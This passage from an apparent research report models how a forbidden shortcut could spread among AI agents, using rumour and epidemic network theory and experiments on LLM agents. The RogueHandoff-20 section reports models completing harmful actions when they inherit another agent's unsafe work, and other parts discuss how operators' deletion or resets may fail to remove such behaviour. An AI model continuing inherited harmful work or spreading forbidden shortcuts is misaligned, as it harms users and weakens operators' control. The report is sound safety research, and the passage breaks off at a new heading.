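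The coordinator and its workers show why. If a worker is the seed, its first call must go to the coordinator, who then tells about 38 other workers. The average total is about 40, exactly the same as when the coordinator starts. In larger networks, too, a seed with few links always tells at least one member before it stops, and that member is likely to be well connected. For 10,000 members with an average degree of 6, the member at the end of a random link has about 14 links on average. Wherever the rumour begins, it reaches the hubs after a step or two and then spreads in much the same way. In an epidemic, by contrast, the seed may recover before it infects anyone, so its degree affects whether there is an outbreak at all.

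Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno (2011), in *Absence of influential spreaders in rumor dynamics*, tested this on four real networks: 1,133 university email accounts, 1,222 political blogs, 33,235 parts of the internet and 87,569 Twitter users in Spain. Each member served as the seed at least a hundred times. They ranked members by core index, which measures how deep in the network's core a member lies. It is found by repeatedly removing every member with fewer than k remaining links, until all who remain have at least k links among themselves. A member's core index is the highest k at which it remains. Seeds with a high index cause the largest outbreaks in epidemics, but in the rumour simulations, with λ = α = 1, the final reach was almost the same for every index.

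Members of the innermost core were among the first to become stiflers, and Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno describe them as firewalls. They also usually heard more than half of the rumours that the researchers started across the network. If agents followed the stifling rule, a monitor that watched only the hubs would catch most rumours early, but removing the hubs would not necessarily reduce how far a rumour spreads.

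Data on real messages soon contradicted the claim about seeds. *Emergence of influential spreaders in modified rumor models* (Borge-Holthoefer, Meloni and colleagues, 2012) compared the model with Twitter messages from the Spanish Indignados protests, using the same network of followers for both. The Twitter messages reached more users when they began deeper in the network's core, whereas the seed's position made no difference in the model.

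They tried two changes to the model. In the first, spreaders were active only some of the time. The choice of seed still did not matter when the chance of being active was spread uniformly across members, but it did matter when a few members were very active and most were rarely active. The effect was strongest when activity was proportional to the number of links. Rumours from poorly connected seeds then died out quickly, because the members they reached were almost never active, while rumours from hubs spread through the whole system almost regardless of α.

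In the second change, a member who hears the rumour passes it on with probability p and otherwise becomes a stifler at once. In a well-mixed population, the reach r then satisfies r = 1 − exp(−(1 + pλ/α) · r). With λ = α, the reach falls from 80% to 58% if only half of those who hear the rumour repeat it. The choice of seed matters again because its first listeners may all stay silent, and a seed with few links soon has nobody new to tell. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, though, the model resembled the Twitter data only when p was around one in a thousand.

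Both changes are plausible for AI agents. A coordinating agent may run all day and write to everyone, while a worker may run for ten minutes and write to one folder. Many agents may also read about a shortcut without mentioning it to anyone. In either case, where the shortcut first appears could affect how far it spreads.

Seed independence does hold under one other change to the rules. In *A process of rumor scotching on finite populations* (Ferraz de Arruda, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2014), stiflers contact spreaders and try to silence them, much as an agent might warn its colleagues off a forbidden shortcut. On scale-free networks of 10,000 members, the final reach was the same whether the hubs began as spreaders, began as stiflers or had no special role. But every member in these simulations made one attempt per step however many links it had, which removes much of a hub's advantage,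 so the result is only weak evidence about hubs that can write to everyone at once.

### When hubs know hubs, and when members form communities

In the networks discussed so far, a hub's links were no more likely than anyone else's to lead to another hub. But in many social networks, well-connected people tend to know each other. Nekovee and colleagues modelled this by letting a fraction β of each member's links lead to members of the same degree and the rest lead anywhere. They used networks of 100,000 members and set β to 0.2 and 0.4.

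The rumour started faster as β rose, because hubs passed it straight to other hubs. With stifling, it also died out sooner. Correlated networks had a slightly smaller final reach when the spreading rate λ was below about 0.5 and a larger one above that. These results on reach come from runs in which spreaders could also forget, so they do not show what happens with stifling alone.

For stifling alone, the equations give a result for the extreme case in which almost all links join members of the same degree. Each degree class is then nearly an even network of its own, and the few remaining links are enough to bring the rumour into every class. With λ = α, the rumour reaches about 80% of each class, whatever its degree, and so about 80% of the whole population. Strong correlation would therefore undo the reduction in reach that hubs cause, because hubs would mostly call one another, leaving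 poorly connected members to spread the rumour among themselves. At β = 0.2 or 0.4, it would undo the reduction only partly.

Communities are groups with many links inside them and few between them, such as teams of agents that share a folder and occasionally write to other teams. Cui and O'Hare simulated Maki and Thompson's model on a network of 6,000 members in 100 communities, and compared it with random and small-world networks that had the same average number of links. When spreading and stifling were equally fast, the final reach was nearly the same on all three. But the rumour spread more slowly on the community network and had fewer spreaders at its peak, because a spreader linked mostly to members of its own community soon finds that most of them already know the rumour.

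The communities mattered more when stifling was much faster than spreading. In these runs, two members of the same community were linked with probability 0.8, and two members of different communities with probability 0.005. As the ratio of spreading to stifling fell towards 0.1, the final reach on the community network dropped sharply, as if at a threshold, because most rumours ran out of spreaders before leaving their first community. Separating a fleet into teams could therefore confine a shortcut that spreads poorly. It would do little to stop one that agents readily take up, though it would give the operator more time to notice it.

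## How the stopping rule and the contact rule change the prediction

The results so far assume that spreaders stop only when they contact someone who already knows the rumour, and that a member with a hundred links makes a hundred times as many contacts as a member with one. Either assumption may be false for AI agents. An agent may stop because its task has ended, and an agent with a hundred possible readers may still send only three messages. Hubs increase the final reach only if they make many more contacts in total before they stop than other members do.

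### Adding forgetting

On an even network, forgetting adds one term to the equation for spreaders:

ds/dt = λk · i · s − αk · s · (s + r(t)) − δ · s

The equation for stiflers gains the same term with a plus sign. Counting contacts as before gives the final reach

r = 1 − exp(−ε r), with ε = (λ + α)k / (αk + δ).

When δ is zero, ε is 1 + λ/α and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With six links per copy and λ, α and δ all at 1 an hour, ε is 12/7 and the reach is 70%, compared with 80% when δ is zero.

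The rumour can spread only if ε is above 1, which means (λ + α)k > αk + δ. The αk on each side cancels and leaves λk > δ. On an uneven network, the early growth equation becomes

dS/dt = (λ · E[k²]/E[k] − δ) · S,

so the number of spreaders grows only if

λ/δ > E[k]/E[k²].

Nekovee and colleagues derived this condition, which is also the threshold for an SIR epidemic. It doesn't depend on stifling because very few copies know the rumour at the start. If 1% of the copies know it, a spreader with six links and α = 1 stops through stifling at a rate of 0.06 an hour, but through forgetting at a rate of 1 an hour. If 0.1% know it, the stifling rate falls to 0.006 an hour and the forgetting rate stays at 1.

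### The threshold in networks of finite size

In a random graph, E[k²] is E[k]² + E[k]. With an average degree E[k] of 7, E[k²] is 56, so the threshold E[k]/E[k²] is 7/56 = 0.125. Nekovee and colleagues found 0.12507 when they solved the equations numerically for a network of a million members.

For a scale-free network with an exponent of 3, E[k²]/E[k] is about (m/2) · ln N, where m is the smallest degree, so the threshold is about 2/(m · ln N). Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani obtained this result in *Immunization of complex networks* for a disease that individuals can catch repeatedly. With an average degree of 7, m is 3.5, which gives a threshold of 0.083 for a thousand agents and 0.041 for a million.

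Scale-free networks have no threshold only if they are infinite, a condition researchers often leave out. In finite networks, the threshold falls so slowly with size that reaching 0.01 would take more than 10²⁴ members. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) gives a slightly higher threshold for SIR epidemics, E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]), because members can't infect whoever infected them. This correction raises the two figures to about 0.090 and 0.043, still well below the 0.143 of an even network with seven links per member.

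A rumour with λ/δ = 0.06 would thus die out among a thousand agents but start to spread among a million, where the equations give it a reach of only about 2%. Nekovee and colleagues found that the reach on scale-free networks rises very slowly above the threshold, roughly as exp(−C/λ) for some constant C.

### Where stifling still matters

The stifling rate α cancels because the mean-field equations average over the whole population, ignoring the neighbour who told a spreader the rumour and those it has since told. Suppose every member has seven links and the network has no loops. Without stifling, a spreader tells each of its six ignorant neighbours with probability λ/(λ + δ) before it forgets, so the rumour can spread if λ/δ is above 0.2. If α equals δ, the same kind of count gives a threshold of about 0.51. Stifling therefore more than doubles the threshold on this network, although the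 mean-field equations predict no effect. *Critical threshold and dynamics of a general rumor model on complex networks*, an earlier version of the article by Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, also warns that the equations do not apply directly to networks with many clusters.

The stopping rule also affects how long a weak rumour lasts. Under pure stifling, a lone spreader cannot stop until it has told somebody. With k links and a spreading rate of λ per link, that takes 1/(λk) on average, or ten hours for ten links and λ = 0.01 an hour. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues expect such a rumour to reach only two members but to last longer the lower its spreading rate. Under forgetting, a lone spreader stops after 1/δ on average, whether or not it has told anyone.

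"Forgetting" has two meanings in this literature. Nekovee and colleagues use it for a spreader who becomes a stifler and stays one, as when an agent's task ends. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use it for a stifler who becomes ignorant again, as when an operator clears an agent's memory. The difference can determine whether a rumour survives. *Critical behavior of stochastic rumors on the one-dimensional integer lattice* (Marić and colleagues, 2026) shows that on an endless line of members, where Maki and Thompson's rumour always dies out, two variants with forgetting can survive if the spreading rate is high enough. Presumably members who forget can hear the rumour again, because extra stopping alone could not help it survive. Similarly, clearing agents' memories while other agents still pass on a shortcut could keep the shortcut in circulation.

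### Whether forgetting reverses the effect of hubs

Nekovee and colleagues found that, under stifling alone, a rumour's final reach was larger on a random graph than on a scale-free network. Under forgetting alone, with λ = δ = 1, its final reach was larger on the scale-free network, where it also spread faster.

This happens because the stopping rule determines how many calls a hub makes. Under stifling, a hub soon calls someone who already knows the rumour and stops, so in the mean-field equations it makes no more calls on average than any other member. Under forgetting, it keeps calling along all its links for an average time of 1/δ, so a hub with a hundred links makes 25 times as many calls as a member with four.

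This does not mean that hubs always increase the reach under forgetting. Let T be the total of S over the whole course of the rumour. A member with k links never hears the rumour with probability exp(−λkT), and everyone who hears it spreads it for 1/δ on average, so

T = (1/δ) · Σ k · P(k) · (1 − exp(−λkT)) / E[k].

Solving this for T gives the final reach, r = 1 − Σ P(k) · exp(−λkT). The table shows the results for networks with an average degree of about 7. The smallest degree in the scale-free network is 4.

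| λ/δ | Even network | Random graph | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.30 | 82% | 79% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| 1.00 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

Hubs greatly increase the reach of weak rumours, which would otherwise die out or stay small. When λ/δ is about 0.2 or higher, a rumour reaches at least as many members on the even network as on the scale-free one, because poorly connected members of the scale-free network receive fewer calls, just as they do under stifling. The reversal that Nekovee and colleagues report at λ/δ = 1 is a difference of about 3 members in a thousand. It probably arises because 8% of the random graph's members have three links or fewer, while nobody on the scale-free network does. Whether hubs increase or reduce the spread of a shortcut therefore depends on how readily agents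 take it up as well as on why they stop passing it on.

Forgetting also makes the choice of seed matter. If λ = δ, a seed with four links has a 20% chance of stopping before it tells anyone, while a hub with a hundred links has a 1% chance.

Without stifling, hubs are also a better target for an operator who wants to stop the spread. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an epidemic in which members can be reinfected, on a scale-free network with an average degree of 6. Making random members immune did not end the epidemic until nearly everyone was immune, but making about 16% immune was enough when those were the best-connected members. With stifling, hubs that have stopped passing on the behaviour already help block its spread, so isolating hubs may achieve much less.

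### Weaker forms of stifling

*Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* also tests two rules that make it harder for a spreader to stop. Under the first, a spreader stops only after contact with a stifler, and under the second, only after contact with another spreader. The table gives the final reach on scale-free networks of 10,000 members with an average degree of 6 and λ = 1.

| Who can stop a spreader | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
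|---|---|---|
| Spreaders and stiflers | 0.592 | 0.818 |
| Stiflers only | 0.857 | 0.967 |
| Spreaders only | 0.985 | 0.997 |

If only stiflers can stop a spreader, the process must start with one stifler, or nobody could ever stop. Spreaders then rarely stop until stiflers are common, by which time most members have heard the rumour. If only other spreaders can stop a spreader, the last few spreaders seldom meet, so they keep calling for a long time. Moreno, Nekovee and Pacheco found that under this rule the rumour lasted more than twice as long as under either of the other rules.

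Hubs reduce the reach under these rules too. On an even network with λ = α, if only stiflers can stop a spreader, the product of the fractions of ignorants and stiflers stays constant, so a population of 10,000 that starts with one stifler ends with about one ignorant. If only spreaders can stop one another, the fraction of spreaders is −i · ln i, where i is the fraction of ignorants, so the rumour keeps spreading until no ignorants are left. Nearly everyone hears the rumour in both cases, compared with 86% and 98.5% respectively on the scale-free network.

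An agent that stops posting a shortcut when it sees another agent post it would follow the spreaders-only rule. If the first agent also stopped when a colleague replied that it already knew the shortcut, it would follow the ordinary stifling rule, and the shortcut could reach far fewer agents.

### When hubs make no more contacts than others

In all these equations, a member contacts others at a fixed rate per link, so members with more links make more contacts. *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, points out that a salesman with many acquaintances cannot phone them all at once. In their SIR model, every infected member makes the same number of contacts, A, with randomly chosen neighbours in each time step, and stays infected for one step on average.

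The threshold in this model is λ = 1/A on every network where the mean-field equations apply. An infected member makes A contacts before it recovers, regardless of its degree. At the start, nearly all of these contacts are with susceptible members, and it infects a fraction λ of them. In simulations with A = 2, Yang and colleagues found the same threshold on random and scale-free networks, and it did not fall as the scale-free network grew. *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* reports the same for epidemics in which members can be infected again. Hubs still caught the infection first, but they passed it on no faster than other members.

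The equations of Yang and colleagues also lead to a formula for the final reach:

r = 1 − Σ P(k) · exp(−λA · r · k/E[k])

This is the earlier formula for stifling, with λA in place of 1 + λ/α. If λA is 2, the infection reaches 80% of an even network and about 59% of a scale-free one, the same shares as a rumour under stifling with λ = α. Hubs reduce the reach even without stifling, because they receive many contacts after they are already infected and make no more contacts than other agents do.

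Fixing the number of contacts changes less under stifling. The formula for the reach is based on contacts over the whole course of the rumour and doesn't depend on how fast each member makes them, so hubs still reduce the reach by the same amount, but they no longer speed up the start.

For an AI fleet, the limit on contacts could be a cap on messages, a time limit or an instruction to report to only one other agent. An agent allowed ten individual messages per task can contact at most ten others, whether it has links to ten agents or a thousand. If it can instead send one message to every agent it is linked to, the number it contacts grows in proportion to its links.

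### The same equation in a computer network

Computer scientists faced these questions when they used rumours to keep databases up to date. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; work first presented in 1987) describes a network at Xerox in which several hundred servers stored copies of the same directory. With 300 servers, mailing corrections to every server could produce 90,000 messages a night, more than the network could carry.

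One of their solutions was a rumour process. A server with a new update calls random servers and passes it on. Whenever it calls one that already has the update, it loses interest with probability 1/c. The final share of servers that receive the update satisfies

r = 1 − exp(−(1 + c) r),

which is the equation for an even network with c = λ/α, so about 20% of servers miss the update at c = 1.

Demers and colleagues also considered a "blind" version, in which a server loses interest with probability 1/c after every call, whether or not the other server already has the update. This is forgetting, with time measured in calls instead of hours. In simulations with 1,000 servers, 96% missed the update at c = 1, because each server made only one call on average. At c = 2, 20% missed it, the same share the equation gives for stifling at c = 1, where servers also make two calls on average.

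In every version where servers push updates to others, the share of servers that missed the update was about exp(−m), where m is the number of messages sent per server. So when every node can reach every other, the stopping rule affects how far an update spreads only by changing the number of messages. On a network with hubs, the spread also depends on which nodes send and receive the messages.

The last server to receive the update got it after 32 to 38 rounds in the blind version, but after about 17 when servers counted their wasted calls and stopped at a set number. Part of that difference arises because servers in the blind version stopped at random instead of counting, so it does not measure the effect of feedback alone.

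### Push and pull

A rumour process can miss some servers, so Demers and colleagues backed it up with a process they called anti-entropy. Every server regularly picks another at random and the two compare their databases. Servers never stop doing this, so every update eventually reaches every server, and the shape of the network affects only how long that takes.

*Randomized Rumor Spreading* (Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues, 2000) analysed a simple form of this process, in which every member calls one random member per round. Under push, a caller that knows the rumour tells the member it calls. Under pull, a caller that doesn't know the rumour learns it from the member it calls, if that member knows it. Push–pull allows both. For AI agents, a direct message is a push, and looking in a colleague's folder is a pull.

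Push works well at the start, when nearly every call by a member who knows the rumour reaches someone new. Near the end, most calls reach members who already know it, and the share still ignorant falls only by a factor of about 2.7 per round. Under pull, an ignorant member stays ignorant only if it calls another ignorant member, so the ignorant share roughly squares each round, from 10% to 1% to 0.01%. Push–pull combines push's fast start with pull's fast finish. While few members know the rumour, each of them calls one member and receives one call on average, so their number triples every round.

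If every member can call every other, push takes about 17 rounds to reach a thousand members and 34 to reach a million. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) gives the expected time for push–pull as log₃ n + log₂ ln n, plus or minus a constant. That comes to about 9 rounds for a thousand members and 16 for a million.

The choice of protocol matters far more in networks with hubs. Suppose the coordinator has 999 workers who can contact only it, and nobody ever stops spreading the rumour. Under push alone, the coordinator calls one worker per round, often one it has already told, so it needs about 7,500 rounds to reach them all. Under pull alone, a rumour that starts with a worker spreads only once the coordinator happens to call that worker, which takes about a thousand rounds. Under push–pull, the worker tells the coordinator in the first round and all the others fetch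 the rumour in the second.

The same contrast appears on networks that grow by preferential attachment, such as Barabási and Albert's. Push or pull alone needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of n. Doerr, Fouz and Friedrich proved in *Social networks spread rumors in sublogarithmic time* (2011) that push–pull takes time proportional to log n. If members avoid calling the same neighbour twice in a row, the time falls to the order of log n / log log n, according to *Breaking the log n barrier on rumor spreading* (2015). Members with few links account for much of this speed because they call each neighbour often, fetching a rumour from one hub and delivering it to another. The theorems leave the constants open, so we cannot use them to calculate how many rounds a fleet of a thousand would need.

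### A shared board

A shared board is a hub that agents pull from. The derivation below is original to this report, although anti-entropy is a close parallel.

Suppose one agent writes a shortcut on a board and the text stays there. Each of the other agents reads the whole board at random times, at an average rate of ρ an hour. The fraction i of agents who have not seen the shortcut then satisfies di/dt = −ρ · i, so after t hours the fraction who have seen it is

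1 − exp(−ρt).

The share of agents that have seen the shortcut tends to 1. If agents read the board once an hour on average, 63% have seen it after one hour, 95% after three, and all but about one in a thousand after seven. There is no threshold, and neither α nor δ appears in the formula. New readers keep seeing the text even if the agent that wrote it stops at once and no reader repeats it.

The board has the same position in the network as the coordinator in the earlier example, which reached about 40 of a thousand copies before it contacted one that already knew and stopped. A board never stops, because it doesn't react to readers who already know. Readers also come to it, so it can serve any number of them in the same hour.

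Three changes to the assumptions can keep exposure below 100%.

- **Short sessions.** If agents' sessions end at a rate of d an hour, an agent that is running when the text appears sees it with probability ρ/(ρ + d). With hourly reading and sessions that last two hours on average, that is 67%.
- **Crowding out.** Suppose agents read only the latest 50 posts and new posts arrive at 100 an hour. Each post is then visible for half an hour, and 39% of agents who read hourly see it. But 39% of a thousand agents is about 390 readers, so if just one reader in a hundred posts the shortcut again, each post leads to about four more. The board then behaves like an epidemic with a reproduction number of about 4.
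- **Deletion.** If an operator deletes the text after half an hour, exposure also stops at 39%, unless agents have kept copies. Demers and colleagues found that deleting an entry from one database did not work, because other servers soon copied it back. They had to spread a notice of the deletion in the same way as the updates themselves.

The formula describes exposure, not adoption, which a board may also affect, for example by showing how many others have endorsed the shortcut.

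### The rules side by side

The table compares networks of the same average degree with and without hubs. The rows for stifling assume a rumour that would spread widely even without hubs.

| Why members stop | How they make contact | Effect of hubs on final reach | Effect of hubs on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stifling | Along every link | Lower: 59% instead of 80% if λ = α | Faster start |
| Stifling | Same number of contacts for everyone | Lower by the same amount | No effect on early growth |
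| Forgetting | Along every link | Much higher for weak rumours, somewhat lower for stronger ones, almost none for very strong ones | Faster start |
| Forgetting | Same number of contacts for everyone | Lower | No effect on early growth |
| They never stop | One call per round, push or pull alone | None: everyone hears | Much slower finish |
| They never stop | One call per round, push–pull | None: everyone hears | Still fast: time grows no faster than log n |
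| The board keeps the text | Agents read the board | Higher: all regular readers see it | Depends on how often agents read |

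## Experiments on single agents: how taking up and passing on a behaviour differs from human gossip

The rumour model assumes that one contact is enough to persuade someone, that the message arrives intact, that tellers stop once the news is old, and that each listener responds independently of the others. Experiments on people and on AI agents cast doubt on all four assumptions, though in different ways. The assumption about when tellers stop determines which row of the stopping-rule table applies to agents, and it has the least evidence behind it.

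### How many peers it takes

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough for someone to adopt a behaviour, while complex contagion requires reinforcement from several peers. Gossip looks like simple contagion, since hearing a story once is enough to know it, but a change in behaviour may need more than one contact.

Damon Centola tested this in 2010 with people in online health communities. Some communities were clustered, so that a member's contacts were also linked to one another, and others were random networks. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* summarises his finding that behaviour spread more widely and quickly in the clustered communities. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* attributes this to the redundant links inside a cluster, which gave people several signals to adopt instead of one.

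Other experiments with people do not show the same advantage. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a game in which each could contribute to a common pot. They arranged the players on five networks, from separate cliques to a random graph. The network's shape had no significant effect on average contributions. Later work that Banerjee and Moghaddas cite suggests that clustering helps only when people hardly ever adopt a behaviour without reinforcement and nearly always adopt it with reinforcement.

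Banerjee and Moghaddas measured the same thing for AI agents, one agent at a time. Their agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Each agent received a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston and was told how many of its ten peers had accepted it. The agent then had to answer with one word, "adopt" or "decline". The researchers raised the number of accepting peers from zero to ten and read the probability of adoption directly from the model's output.

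That probability followed an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. It stayed low while few peers endorsed the claim, climbed steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. The threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the agent is as likely to adopt as to decline, and three things moved it:

- **The claim.** Less plausible temperatures needed more endorsements, though with enough of them the agent accepted even implausible ones.
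- **The source.** A plausible claim needed 3 endorsing peers if they were experts, but 9.4 if they were unreliable (the fraction comes from interpolating between whole numbers).
- **The agent's persona**, a description of its character in its instructions. Credulous agents adopted plausible and implausible claims alike after one endorsement. Hardened and sceptical agents never adopted any claim, whatever their peers thought.

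Background beliefs mattered too. A forecast of 22°C had a fairly low threshold in normal weather, but a much higher one if the researchers first told the agent to expect a heat wave or a cold snap. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that claim, source and persona all affect the threshold through one quantity, which is how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. A single dimension accounted for 98% of the variation in thresholds.

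People who share news seem to treat surprise differently from agents. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which false stories travelled faster and farther than true ones, partly because they were more surprising. The comparison is loose, because sharing a story is not the same as believing it, but implausibility may slow a claim's spread among agents and speed it up among people.

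The threshold in this experiment depends partly on the instructions. The standard persona described the agent as somebody who tends to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. Without that sentence, the same model might have followed its peers less or produced a different curve. The sigmoid is therefore good evidence of how agents respond when instructed to weigh their peers' views, but weaker evidence of how they respond by default.

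### What a threshold does to hubs and clusters

Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 such agents on a network, made some believers, and let the rest decide according to how many of their neighbours believed. They compared a clustered ring with a random network that had the same average degree. For claims near the tipping point, the belief reached 67% of the agents on the clustered network and 43% on the random one. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the figures were 83% and 65%. When the claims were predictions about commuting times instead of temperatures, they were 62% and 48%.

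Clusters help a shortcut spread when each agent adopts it only after two of its neighbours have. Suppose a thousand agents form a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, and two adjacent agents start with the shortcut. The next agent along is linked to both, so it adopts the shortcut. The one after that is linked to the new adopter and to one of the original two, so it adopts too, and the shortcut spreads around the whole ring. If the same number of links join agents at random, two linked starters have only about a 1% chance of sharing a neighbour, so the shortcut nearly always stops with them. Clusters hinder a rumour that needs only one contact, as in Zanette's simulations of small-world networks.

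A threshold also weakens hubs. A coordinator that writes to 999 workers gives each of them only one endorsement, so if the workers need two, it convinces nobody, however many messages it sends. It would convince more of them if they regarded it as an expert. The rumour model guarantees that the seed always tells somebody, but this matters much less with a threshold, because a single seed may not convince anyone it tells.

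Once a belief had spread, it was hard to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers to the population until the belief took over, then removed them all. The ordinary agents were free to give the belief up, but the whole population kept it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The gap between the results when adding permanent believers and when removing them was nearly four times as wide for implausible claims as for plausible ones. Implausible claims took more pressure to establish, but agents held on to them just as firmly once their neighbours agreed.

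An operator would then need to do more than remove the first source. Resetting agents one at a time might not work either, because a reset agent's neighbours would all still endorse the belief. The evidence is narrow, though. It covers only two models (with 3 and 7 billion parameters), 30 agents, and harmless predictions that nobody could check at the time. By contrast, an agent can try out a forbidden shortcut, and the shortcut may also conflict with what the agent has learned in training.

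### Passing on is a separate decision

An agent can believe a claim without repeating it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured repetition directly. They told agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to act as social media users who want to maximise engagement, showed them a political post, and said how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They tested each combination 200 times.

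Agents shared a post on the right to own a gun with probability 0.82 when one of their three contacts had shared it. For each of the other three posts, two on migration and one on the police, the probability was at most 0.23. The model and instructions were the same for all four posts, so whether one contact is enough (simple contagion) or several are needed (complex contagion) depends on the message and not only on the agent.

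The response also depended on how many accounts the agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had. When 20 of its 100 contacts had, the same fraction, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had. One with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18, a larger number but a much smaller fraction. So if sharing is equally common across the network, hubs become more likely than not to share before other agents do. This gives hubs some of the early role they have in the rumour model, though for a different reason.

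Sometimes a hub's message alone is enough to persuade an agent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to pick a safe refuge from a chemical cloud. It chose the wrong place when it read only the hub's message, but the right one when it also read messages from two other agents, each of which gave a different fact. Extra contacts can therefore protect an agent as well as persuade it, if they bring different information and not just more agreement.

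### Taking over another agent's unfinished work

Endorsements are a thin kind of message. Agents in working systems also pass each other plans, notes and half-finished tasks, and here a single exposure can be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated tasks that include customer refunds, medical email and the shutdown of a model. Every agent faced each task under three conditions:

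1. **Normal.** The agent received a legitimate task.
2. **Direct request.** The agent received a plain request to do something harmful.
3. **Handoff.** The agent received another agent's unsafe work in progress, aimed at the same harmful goal, and an instruction to continue.

A task counted as ending in harm only if the agent itself carried out the forbidden action, so harmful talk and failed attempts did not count. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm for the four models tested in the standard format.

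| Model | Normal | Direct request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Two other models received the unsafe work in a different text format. One, which a third party supplied under the name GPT-5.5, did harm in none of its normal tasks, in 21% of direct requests and in 53% of handoffs.

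The gap between the first column and the last matters most for spread. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still follow one already under way. A developer who tests agents one at a time on ordinary tasks would see only the first column. The gap between the second column and the last shows that an agent that refuses a harmful request may still do the same thing when it inherits the work. For Qwen, this difference rests on only three tasks, one of which changed in the opposite direction, but for DeepSeek all nine tasks that changed became harmful.

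The amount of work the agent inherited greatly affected how often it did harm. When Wu and colleagues cut the material off at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, GLM-5.3-flash did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of tasks, and DeepSeek did harm in none. But DeepSeek was not resisting, since in all 60 of those runs it ran out of time or left the task unresolved, and it never corrected the problem.

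The experiment has several limits. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and a harm rate of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The researchers prepared the unsafe work themselves, so it may not resemble what agents write when they go wrong unprompted. They also presented it as the recipient's own preceding history, which carries more authority than a stranger's note on a shared board. An agent may treat such a note with more suspicion. The test also stops at one recipient, so it does not measure whether the behaviour spreads further.

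So the first assumption holds for some messages but not others. At least in small models, a bare report that others approve seems to need several sources to have an effect, while a nearly finished piece of work may need only one reader.

### What survives retelling

The rumour model assumes that a rumour stays the same as it spreads, which is rarely true among people. Psychologists have passed stories along chains of people since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of such chains predict that the content drifts towards what the listeners already expect. Warnings change in a similar way. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports that people tend to pass on only the parts that fit their own view of a risk, which can strengthen the group's first impression even when the original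 information contradicted it.

*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* describes an experiment in which people retold 21 short stories in chains of three. The stories stayed largely as surprising even when the facts were lost, so a human rumour can keep its appeal as it loses its details.

AI agents change a story less than people do when they retell it. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) found this for ChatGPT in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, and *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* puts the share of new words and concepts in each human retelling at 55 to 60%. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured how many facts survive when work briefs pass through six agents in a row, each seeing only the previous agent's message. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. With a strong model,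 at least 97% of the facts survived in every message format tested, compared with 61 to 82% for a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

Suppose a shortcut works only if five details are all correct, and each detail survives independently. After six handoffs, the strong model would deliver a working version at least 87% of the time, and the weak one between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the format. A group of weak agents might therefore lose the working version of a complicated shortcut after a few handoffs but keep talking about it, much as people keep retelling a story after losing its details.

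Zeng also replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83 to 100% of these chains, about as often as a correct name survived. The agents had little chance of correcting it, since nothing else in the brief revealed the right name.

These agents were told to preserve everything, but agents pass material on less accurately when their task is to use or reshape it. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy dropped from 91% to 23% over five stages of delegated work. In a small example from *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), one agent had to look up data and hand another agent a task due "next Friday". With GPT-4o-mini, the first agent worked out the right date, but it was lost in the handoff. With Qwen3.5-27B, the first agent chose the wrong date and the second acted on it.

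Giving a model a persona can bring back human-like distortion. Maurya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of ten news articles 30 times in succession while playing one of 21 characters, and checked after every rewrite how many of ten factual questions the text still answered. When the model played a young parent, the text lost 5.5 answers on average over the chain. When it played a medical or technology expert, an investigative journalist or a neutral news agency, the text lost fewer than two. They label losses of more than three answers "propaganda", which overstates the result, because a rewrite that leaves out a fact scores the same as one that falsifies it.

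Unlike people in conversation, agents can also pass something on by copying a file or pasting a text with no change at all. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34% of messages in the first three and a half days on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, were exact duplicates of widely copied templates. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) puts the share of exact duplicates among comments at 51%. A shortcut that is shared as a script, or that stays on a board where everybody reads the original, remains the same however many agents read it. The second assumption therefore fits agents better than it fits people.

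### Whether agents stop when the news is old

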